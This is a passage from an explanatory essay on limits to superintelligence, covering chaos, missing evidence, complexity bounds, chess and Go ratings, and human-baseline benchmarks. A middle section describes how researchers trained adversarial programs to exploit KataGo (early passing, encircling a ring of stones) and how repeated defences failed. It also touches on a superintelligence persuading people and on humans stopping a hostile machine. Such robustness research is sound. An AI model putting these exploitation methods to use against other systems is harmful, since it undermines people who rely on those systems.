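It is harder to judge how unpredictability would affect competition between people and machines. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that high intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails, so people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence is worth less in a chaotic setting, but thinks their conclusion unlikely, because many things that people do badly aren't inherently unpredictable and greater intelligence still gives some advantage amid chaos.

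AI Impacts also argues that people may be harder to manipulate than some fear. Parts of the brain can behave chaotically, with errors growing noticeably in under a second, so even a perfect copy would soon diverge from the original in those respects. A superintelligence therefore couldn't test a thousand remarks on a simulated person and pick the one certain to work. But this limits only persuasion that depends on such a simulation, and salespeople and con artists already persuade people without one.

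### Evidence that thinking can't replace

Even in a perfectly predictable world, a thinker can't deduce what the evidence doesn't contain. In his short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, thinks this is wrong or at least misleading.

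titotal grants that a few frames would reveal a great deal, such as that objects exist in three dimensions and that they accelerate. But the video wouldn't reveal that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> newtons, enough to move each of them roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder.

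A video of two apples falling side by side would count against Newton's theory, because the apples move downwards and not towards each other. To keep the theory, the machine would have to suppose that an object about 10<sup>25</sup> times heavier than an apple lies out of sight. Other explanations fit equally well, such as a camera on an accelerating spaceship. Physicists settled such questions with special equipment. Henry Cavendish used a 160 kg ball and shielded his apparatus from the slightest draught, and the case for Einstein over Newton required precise astronomy. titotal's essay includes a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made with software that contains neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

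Yudkowsky's wording could also mean only that the machine considers relativity as one possibility. AIXI would meet that weaker condition before seeing any apple, since it considers every computable law from the start. But a theory on an endless list is no use until evidence favours it. titotal also concedes that no real AI would have so little evidence. For example, an AI that had read a physics textbook would not have to work out relativity from the apple.

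More evidence of the same kind may not help either. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give an example from a May 2024 election poll. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. His true support could have been anywhere from 0.7%, if no nonrespondents supported him, to 99.4%, if they all did. Polling ten times as many people at the same response rate would not narrow this range, because its width is the proportion of people who don't respond.

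Pollsters can narrow the range only with a different kind of data or an assumption. If they assume that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did, they get exactly 54.4%, but they have no good reason to believe that assumption. If they assume that the two groups differ by at most five percentage points, they get a range from about 49.5% to 59.3%. Medicine has the same problem permanently, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have done on another.

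Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI built on current machine learning will do better than people at this, though they don't rule out that a new paradigm might. Developers of current systems usually fill gaps in their data by assuming that data are missing at random, as pollsters do. Dominitz and Manski also know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, which challenges the weights in the Legg-Hutter score.

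Their arithmetic supports only part of this conclusion. The range from 0.7% to 99.4% applies to any pollster, human or machine, who has only those responses. But choosing a credible assumption takes judgement, and the arithmetic doesn't rule out a machine having better judgement. An AI that knew more about the people who ignore pollsters might be able to defend a narrower range or find a way to get them to answer.

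### Why complexity limits seldom bind

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A program could find the shortest round trip through 20 cities by checking every order, of which there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A computer a million times faster could handle only 24 cities in the same time, so, as with chaos, an enormous increase in power seems to make almost no difference.

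The writer Ramez Naam argued against the intelligence explosion by supposing that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. If so, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only about 1.4 times (√2) as intelligent as that team. The new AI would be about 70% as intelligent as its designer, and the explosion would stop.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies that such limits seldom matter in practice. Computers have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. They did both without checking every order. The theory is mostly about methods that must give a perfect answer in the worst case, whereas a delivery company has ordinary cases and needs only a route that is nearly the shortest. *10 quick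 takes about AGI* makes the same point about worst cases.

Gwern adds that one can often change the problem to make it easier. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can manage if someone puts barcodes on the floor. Shared limits also don't imply equal ability, because two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one of them has faster hardware and better methods. Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but a capable AI might obtain more. A theorem about worst cases therefore can't rule out an intelligence explosion, though none of these points shows that one will happen.

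The investment firm Pebblebed takes the opposite view in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. It argues that fears about AI rest on intuitions about a word with no technical definition, and that computational hardness is a sturdier basis for deciding what AI can and can't do. But chess and Go are also hard in the theoretical sense when generalised to larger boards, and computers still beat everyone at the ordinary versions. Hardness is more exactly defined than intelligence, but it doesn't address the question people usually ask about superintelligence.

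### What AI did to the limits in 2026

Gwern also warned that some apparent barriers rest on conjectures that might turn out to be false. One such conjecture was the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the work needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of variables. In *What AI math is like*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) lists its disproof among recent discoveries by AI.

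Another supposed limit concerned the Fourier transform, which converts a series of measurements, such as a sound recording, into the frequencies it contains. The obvious method takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> operations for *n* measurements. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about *n* log *n*. For a million measurements, this reduces the count from a trillion operations to about 20 million. For decades nobody found a method whose operation count grew more slowly, or knew whether one existed.

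In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that does slightly better. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes its running time as *n* times the logarithm of *n*, with the logarithm raised to the power 0.9999999999999. Ignoring constant factors, the saving on a million measurements would be far less than one operation. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to deploy the method soon, and Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, stresses that it is faster only in a very theoretical sense.

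OpenAI's release also included a method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. Experts had widely believed that nobody could improve on the *n* log *n* method that David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found in 2019, and the new method showed that they were wrong. Vitalik describes it as "galactic", meaning that its constant factors are too large for it to help with numbers of any practical size.

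On 24 November OpenAI went further and proved how few operations the Fourier transform needs. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the proof is about linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two available values. The minimum is about *n* times the square root of log *n*, give or take arbitrarily small powers of the logarithm. For a million measurements that is roughly 4.5 million operations, again ignoring constant factors. The proof is computer-checkable, and an outsider has rebuilt and rechecked it.

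No superintelligence will find a linear circuit that beats this bound for large *n*. It could still look for a method outside the proof's assumptions, such as one that works directly on the binary digits of the measurements.

Experts had also been too optimistic about what was possible. The work needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers grows as *n* to some power. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the best possible power was 2, but OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4. In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a conjecture from the 1970s, which Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They showed that any formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid, must grow faster than any fixed power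 of the grid's size.

Within their assumptions, these proofs apply to a superintelligence as much as to a student. Experts' unproven beliefs about limits don't constrain any intelligence, and in 2026 AI showed that some of those beliefs were too strict and others too loose.

### A faster mind or a different one

A machine could stay within all these limits and still think in ways that people can't follow. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a mind equivalent to a human one but much faster, from *strong superhumanity*, which is something more, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of this would produce any human insight. Bostrom later made much the same distinction between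 speed and quality superintelligence.

The dog example shows that speed isn't always enough. But the gap between people and a superintelligence may not be like the gap between dogs and people, because people may have crossed a threshold that dogs haven't.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" and argues that they can understand anything that anyone can explain. Part of his case comes from computing. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and a person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program step by step. So a person could in principle carry out whatever a machine's thinking consists of. On this view, a superintelligence would differ from people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both by building computers.

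The weak point is "in principle". One human-level AI is assumed to perform 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. A person working by hand at one operation per second, without sleeping, would need about three million years to reproduce one second of its thinking.

Gwern makes a similar objection with an ant. An ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant has ever existed, and if one did, the understanding would be in the notebooks, not the ant. Deutsch can answer the point about the notebooks, because he holds that people understand by inventing and criticising explanations, which is more than copying out steps. He has less of an answer to the point that no such ant exists, because if an explanation takes a thousand years to learn, being able to learn it in principle makes no practical difference to anyone alive.

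### Whether people are general

The same gap between principle and practice appears in a public argument over whether human intelligence is general. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, says it isn't. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes one of his examples. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun says that if a person's fibres were shuffled at random, even in infancy, that person would never learn to see as well as other people do, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the picture.

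A computer could undo the shuffle by finding which fibres tend to be active together. A million fibres make about 500 billion pairs, so checking them all at a billion comparisons a second would take just over eight minutes. A person comparing one pair a second would need about 16,000 years. Even then, having the finished map on paper wouldn't restore anyone's sight.

Yampolskiy also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who points out that people are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of cities but bad at finding a long one, where they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest remaining city. The two tasks are almost identical mathematically, so the difference probably comes from what human brains evolved to do. Chollet also says that people effectively cannot handle four or more dimensions. That is true of picturing them, but mathematicians use algebra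 to work with any number of dimensions. Deutsch could fairly cite this as an example of people overcoming an inborn limit.

Hassabis and Musk argued that brains could in principle learn anything computable, and accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which the Legg-Hutter score measures. Goldfeder and colleagues deny the confusion and say that people have neither kind. They think we believe our intelligence is general only because we can't perceive our blind spots.

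The two sides are mostly answering different questions, so both could be right. Hassabis and Musk describe a brain with unlimited resources, while LeCun's group describes the brains that people have. People's failure to notice blind spots is not evidence that they have any. The shuffled nerve and the long routes are better evidence because they identify particular tasks.

Yampolskiy suggests making the practical question precise by estimating how fast an average person learns a task, and counting the task as impossible for humans if 120 years wouldn't be enough. By this test, a difference in speed can amount to a difference in kind, since a machine might learn in seconds what no person could learn in a lifetime. But the result depends on what help the person has. Yampolskiy considers people without computers, and a person with a laptop can do in an afternoon many tasks that would take them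 longer than a lifetime.

### What people can't imagine

David Wolpert, who co-developed the no free lunch theorem, considered a deeper limit on intelligence in his 2022 essay *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?* People, unlike a single-celled paramecium, can wonder whether some things are beyond their understanding, but Wolpert doubts that this frees them from similar limits. He is especially suspicious of language. All human mathematics and science consists of finite strings of symbols, and he asks whether this reflects the nature of reality or only that of human minds. If it reflects only our minds, there may be parts of reality that nobody could write down, and we would have no way of noticing.

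Deutsch rejects the possibility of something beyond human explanation as an appeal to the supernatural. That seems too quick, because such a thing could still obey laws. But Wolpert offers mostly questions rather than proofs, and if we can't imagine something, that may equally be because it doesn't exist.

Even if Wolpert's suspicion is correct, an AI might not escape the limit. A computer program is itself a finite string of symbols, and so is everything it prints. A digital superintelligence could work with strings far too long for any human to read, but that would only be an advantage in speed and memory. It would be strongly superhuman in Vinge's sense only if some thoughts need more than speed and memory, and if a machine that manipulates symbols could have them.

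The mathematics of 2026 gives some evidence of how far people can follow a machine that outdoes them. AI found a multiplication method that experts had thought impossible, yet Vitalik set out to explain it in an ordinary article that begins with 1234 times 5678. People had failed to discover the idea but could understand it afterwards, as Deutsch would predict. The amount of new material is a greater obstacle. Aaronson writes of what might happen "if and when" mathematicians understand the ideas in all 372 papers that OpenAI released in October. At a month per paper, one specialist would need 31 years to get through them. Meanwhile, mathematicians can have a computer check the proofs, so they can know that a theorem is true long before anyone has had time to learn why.

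## What games show about performance beyond the human level

Machines have outperformed the best people at chess since the 1990s and at Go since the 2010s. Both games have fixed rules and clear results, so people can measure how far ahead a program is and compare two programs that are both far better than any human.

### How a rating predicts results

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised around 1960. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is:

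Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of half a point per game. A player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.76. A 400-point lead raises it to 0.91, ten times the opponent's, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten.

After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen led the world list in December 2026 with 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. Carlsen's expected score against either of them is 0.517, so a draw, which scores 0.5, is 0.017 below expectation. The multiplier for top players is ten, so he would lose 0.17 points.

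### Carlsen against Stockfish

CCRL (2026), a group of volunteers who test chess programs against each other, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May 2026, 988 points above Carlsen. The formula gives him an expected score of 0.0034 per game, equivalent to one draw and no wins in about 148 games.

Strictly speaking, one of these ratings can't be subtracted from the other, because they are on separate scales. The formula uses only differences, so CCRL could add 500 points to every program without changing any prediction about games between programs. Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish would then fall nearly eighteenfold, though neither player had changed. Putting people and programs on one scale would require them to play each other often, and such games would now provide little information about the gap. If the gap is 988 points, Carlsen has about an even chance of losing all of 100 games,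 and that result would fit a gap of 2,000 points even better.

The conditions differ too. Carlsen earned his rating in slow games, while CCRL's figure comes from games with two minutes per side and an extra second per move, on the equivalent of a 2013 desktop processor. Program ratings also vary from list to list. In 2026 CCRL rated Stockfish 18 at 3827 in Chess324 and 4103 in Fischer Random, two variants that shuffle the pieces' starting squares. Chess Engines Diary (2025), a hobbyist's list, and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), from a Swedish association, have lower ratings for other versions.

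| List | Version of Stockfish | Rating | Lead over Carlsen's 2804 | Carlsen's expected points in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF, 2022 | 15 | 3574 | 770 | 11.7 |
| Chess Engines Diary, 2025 | December 2024 build | 3759 | 955 | 4.1 |
| CCRL Blitz, 2026 | 17.1 | 3792 | 988 | 3.4 |
| CCRL Chess324, 2026 | 18 | 3827 | 1,023 | 2.8 |
| CCRL Fischer Random, 2026 | 18 | 4103 | 1,299 | 0.6 |

The gap is therefore uncertain by hundreds of rating points, but on any of these figures Carlsen would score less than 12 points in 1,000 games against Stockfish.

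Programs can also be compared with each other instead of with people. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports 3,000 games in which Stockfish 18 beat Stockfish 15 916 times, lost 142 times and drew the rest, for a score of 63%, or a lead of about 92 Elo points. Nobody could have found this difference by having both programs play Carlsen, because both would have won nearly every game. So in chess, at least, people can distinguish between levels of performance above the human one.

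### Perfect play as a ceiling

Chess also has a highest possible level. In a game with fixed rules and a finite number of positions, one could in principle work backwards from the finished positions to find the best result each side can force. In noughts and crosses that result is a draw, which most adults can get.

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that draughts on the standard board of 64 squares, a game with about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions, ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. The best human player, Marion Tinsley, had played their program Chinook in 1992, winning four games, losing two and drawing 33. Even a perfect program could beat someone like Tinsley only when he made a mistake, which would be rare.

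Nobody has solved chess, though most experts expect it to be a draw as well. If they are right, perfect play has a finite rating. If a program loses half its games against a perfect player and draws the rest, the perfect player scores 0.75 per game, which corresponds to a lead of 191 rating points. If the program loses one game in five and draws the rest, the lead shrinks to 70. A program could therefore be very close to the top of the scale and still make a losing mistake in one game in five.

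In 2011 the computer scientists Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth compared chess players' ratings with the size of their errors and extrapolated to a player who makes none. They estimated a rating of roughly 3,600 for perfect play. Chess programs now have higher ratings than that. Since no player can be better than perfect, either the estimate was too low or the programs' ratings are too high by human standards.

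Games between programs also show that the best ones still make mistakes. In Schröder's test, Stockfish 18 lost 1,398 of its 27,000 games against other programs. It must have made a mistake in each loss unless the opening had already decided the game. But 62% of the games were draws, and strong programs draw so often from balanced openings that testers now commonly use lopsided ones. Programs may have little room left to improve at ordinary chess, though nobody knows how much.

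Goldfeder and colleagues judged Carlsen against the best chess programs. Perfect play would be a better standard, because it doesn't change whenever someone releases a stronger program.

### The human level is a band

"Human level" at chess covers a wide range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest rating on record at 2882. The difference of 2,082 points is more than twice Stockfish's lead over Carlsen on CCRL's blitz list. By the Elo formula, the beginner would be expected to score one point against the record holder in about 160,000 games.

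Programs took about 49 years to cross this range, and throughout that time they were better than some players and worse than others. Go ratings run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 9 dan for a top professional. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) found that programs took more than 30 years to cross that range, finishing in 2017. Progress was much faster on ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph, where AI Impacts (2020) found that programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years. These cases don't suggest a typical speed, but they show that programs can stay at "human level" for decades.

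This matters for the forecasts that Bostrom and Müller collected, because those forecasts counted the wait for superintelligence from a typical person's level. Part of that wait is the time needed to pass all the people who are better than typical.

The date when chess programs passed the best humans also depends on the hardware. The 1997 Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the best programs on ordinary computers were rated only 1631 in 1984 and had passed the best humans by 2005.

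The top of the human range also changes. AI Impacts thinks the record rating of 2882 is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024), which analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players, also suggests that AI has improved human play. Ratings alone can't confirm this, since they would stay the same if everyone improved equally. For the same reason, Carlsen's current rating, his lowest since November 2010, doesn't prove that he plays worse than he used to.

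### A margin measured in stones

Go players also measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs on the board at the start to make the game even.

AlphaGo beat the champions Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017, both without a handicap. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with a two-stone handicap in his favor. That head start is worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin lost the first game badly. He won the second by 4½ points, after an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less space to catch up. He won the last by 11½, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

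The terms favoured Shin in other ways. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that KataGo's advantage over the best human under these conditions is about two stones. Go players have an old saying that a top professional would need about three stones against God, so the gap between the best humans and perfect play may not be much more than two stones.

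The match also shows that a head start can make up for a large difference in skill. In the argument about catastrophe, people would begin with control of nearly all the world's factories, weapons and computers, so it would matter how much more skilled the machine was.

### A weak program that beats KataGo

KataGo can also lose without a handicap. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat it. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, whereas the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To look ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict replies, without access to the network's internal settings. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

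The adversary first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the training against the repaired version of KataGo and got a second adversary with a different method. This adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges the ring's safety and typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before it loses the whole ring.

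Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. A visit is one step in KataGo's search through possible continuations. More searching helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

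The adversary is a poor player and loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its method. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have used the same method against several other leading Go programs.

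### Attempts to repair the flaw

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its training games from positions that contained the trap. This worked against the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own method, which by then included more trap positions. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in case the original network's design caused the flaw.

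| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer version | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these adversaries used some version of the ring. The variations look minor to people, who find the right response about equally easy in each case, but what KataGo learned from one version didn't carry over reliably to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. An attack using this weakness won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits, but was less effective when it searched more.

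The defences did make attacks harder. The December 2023 network lost only 27% of games to the same adversary at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI. After the arms race, an adversary trained from an earlier starting point won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually produce a secure program.

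The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo has trained further since then, and its developers added support for transformers in 2026, but the results for the transformer version suggest that changing the network wouldn't be enough to remove the flaw. Shin's victory is not evidence either way, because reports of his games describe him carefully defending his early lead, not using the ring trick.

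### Whether KataGo is superhuman

Elo ratings can't describe these results, because they assume that a single number for each player can predict how often one will beat another. A win rate of 97.3% would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, which is far above every human champion, yet amateurs beat the adversary.

A high proportion of wins across domains rules out circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, only if each domain ranks the systems consistently. A test that scores each system does this, but contests between pairs of players may not. Go alone contains a circle of this kind, which makes "better" hard to apply.

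KataGo is superhuman if that means doing better than any person against the opponents it normally meets, but not if it means doing at least as well as a competent person against every opponent. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* favours a standard closer to the second. Tseng and colleagues offer a more usable version, calling a Go program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human wouldn't. KataGo fails this test even though its average play is far above the human level.

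The better standard depends on the purpose. A professional who wants advice on an opening can rely on KataGo's average strength, because nobody has set up the position to exploit the program's flaws. If people had to stop a hostile machine, its weaknesses would matter more than its average strength. A machine could be better than everyone at hacking and strategy and still have a flaw that an ordinary person could exploit, if someone found it in time.

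KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals used it regularly, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before them. They found the ring trick by training another program against a copy of KataGo over a very large number of games. After they published it, strong players could beat KataGo, which nobody had been able to do before, even though the program had not changed. Whether KataGo exceeded "human performance" therefore depended partly on what people had learned from another program.

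A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two explanations for the flaw. KataGo might have nearly correct concepts, with one or two errors that more training would remove, or it might have so many errors that a new adversary could always find another. In later experiments, repairs kept failing, which counts against the first explanation. But most of the successful attacks belonged to the same family, and one would expect more variety if KataGo had that many errors.

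### What doesn't carry over from games

CCRL's blitz list rates 2,782 chess programs using nearly two million games between them. Nobody can run an election or a war a hundred times from the same starting position to find out who is better at it. Most useful work doesn't have a winner and a loser, so some researchers have tried to build scales like these ratings for general ability from test questions instead.

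Perfect play is also specific to games with fixed rules. Every chess position has a best possible result, even though nobody can calculate most of them. For a task such as running a company, people would first have to agree on what counts as success, and the range of possible actions has no fixed limit. How far performance could exceed the human level in tasks such as persuasion and forecasting therefore has to be estimated from evidence about those tasks, since chess gives no reason to expect the margin to be large or small.

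It is harder to say whether other AI systems share KataGo's kind of weakness. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy case for defenders, because an attacker has few legal moves and the program is already far better than people. If even a Go program can't be made secure, they expect systems that do open-ended tasks to be harder still to secure. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their attack also relied on practising against a fixed copy of the program, and an opponent who can't get a copy, or who faces a system that keeps learning, may never find the flaw.

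## Measuring people and machines on one scale

Chess programs can earn higher ratings than any human because they play each other. A test made of questions or tasks has no opponents, so comparing machines with people on one requires a human baseline, the measured score of a stated group under stated conditions. To measure ability beyond the best human's, a tester also needs tasks that no person can do and some way of knowing how hard they are.

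### What moves a human baseline

METR gives AI systems over a hundred software tasks and reports the results as a *time horizon*. A 50% time horizon of two hours means METR expects the system to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The system usually works several times faster than the expert.

The result therefore depends on how long people took. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire would, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than experts would need for similar work in their own jobs.

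METR also makes the human times too short by averaging only successful attempts. Someone who gave up after six hours isn't counted, though they would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raises the AI systems' horizons by 28–47%. People also differ in speed. If the human times were consistently off by as much as one tester typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 hours or 28. The time horizons take to double changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis.

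Pay and time limits can also affect how well people score. METR offers its testers bonuses for speed or success and limits each attempt to eight hours. Testers with a weaker incentive might give up sooner on long tasks, which would make people look worse where the comparison is most interesting.

### Rating the tasks first

A system's average score falls when someone adds harder questions, even if the system hasn't changed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by rating how demanding each question is before looking at who can answer it.

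Eighteen scales rate the demands of a task. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+. For example, a puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

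GPT-4o, a language model, then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

The system under test then answers the questions. To measure its ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure probably comes from the demand they are studying. They fit an S-shaped curve to the success rate at each level and define the system's ability as the level at which the curve falls to 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the questions kept for that scale correctly. If the hardest of those questions were each repeated 500 times,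 the model's average score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

The ratings also help predict results on new questions. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. To test such predictions, the researchers trained a simple program to estimate each system's chance of success from a question's ratings. The program can be measured by how often it gives a higher chance to a question the system got right than to one it got wrong, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

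| Questions being predicted | From the ratings | From the question's text |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 84% | 84% |
| From tasks left out of training | 81% | 79% |
| From whole benchmarks left out of training | 75% | 69% |

These are averages for 15 language models, weighted towards the stronger ones. The last column is for a language model trained to make the same predictions. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15, the figure from the ratings fell from 85% to 71% when the benchmark was new. So the method has some predictive value for unfamiliar tasks, but less for the strongest system on the least familiar ones, which is the case that matters most for superintelligence.

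*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratings to test models with fewer questions. It selects 2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and predicts a model's score on the whole exam from its answers to those, with an average error of 2.9%.

The scale is weakest at the top. Zhou and colleagues had very few good questions above level 5, and the best models still answered many of the level-5 questions correctly. To make the curves fall, they added an imaginary result, a success rate of zero at level 20, and gave it as much weight as all the real results together. An ability score above 5 therefore depends partly on where they put the imaginary failure, and would be different if they had chosen level 10 or 30. They propose a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10+, to be used only on questions already rated 5+, but someone would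 still have to work out what a level-9 question looks like.

### Levels as shares of humanity

Zhou and colleagues noticed from education statistics that about one person in 10<sup>*L*−1</sup> could answer a knowledge question of level *L*, and they used this as a rule of thumb for interpreting levels on every scale. By this rule, about 1 person in 10,000 can answer a level-5 question.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to replace the rule of thumb with data. They define a task of level *L* as one at which 1 person in *B*<sup>*L*</sup> succeeds, and they estimate the base *B* for each scale. If *p* is the proportion of the world's population that would succeed, the level is −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*). The table uses a base of 10 and a world population of 8.3 billion. The paper's own levels stop at 5, but the formula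 has no upper limit.

| Level | Proportion who succeed | Expected number of living people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 830 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 million |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 10 million | 830 |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| 12 | 1 in a trillion | 0.008 |

Just below level 10, the expected number of people who could do the task falls to one. The formula still gives a number for level 12, but no test of living people could tell level 12 from level 11. Using these levels means assuming that difficulty keeps rising in the same way for tasks that no living person can do.

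This kind of scale would make "smarter than a human" more exact. A definition could specify which humans by how rare their ability is, and state how many levels count as "greatly exceeds." But the scale measures people working alone under exam conditions. Designing and building an airliner would rank far above level 10 because no single person could do it, yet companies do it routinely.

### How good the population estimates are

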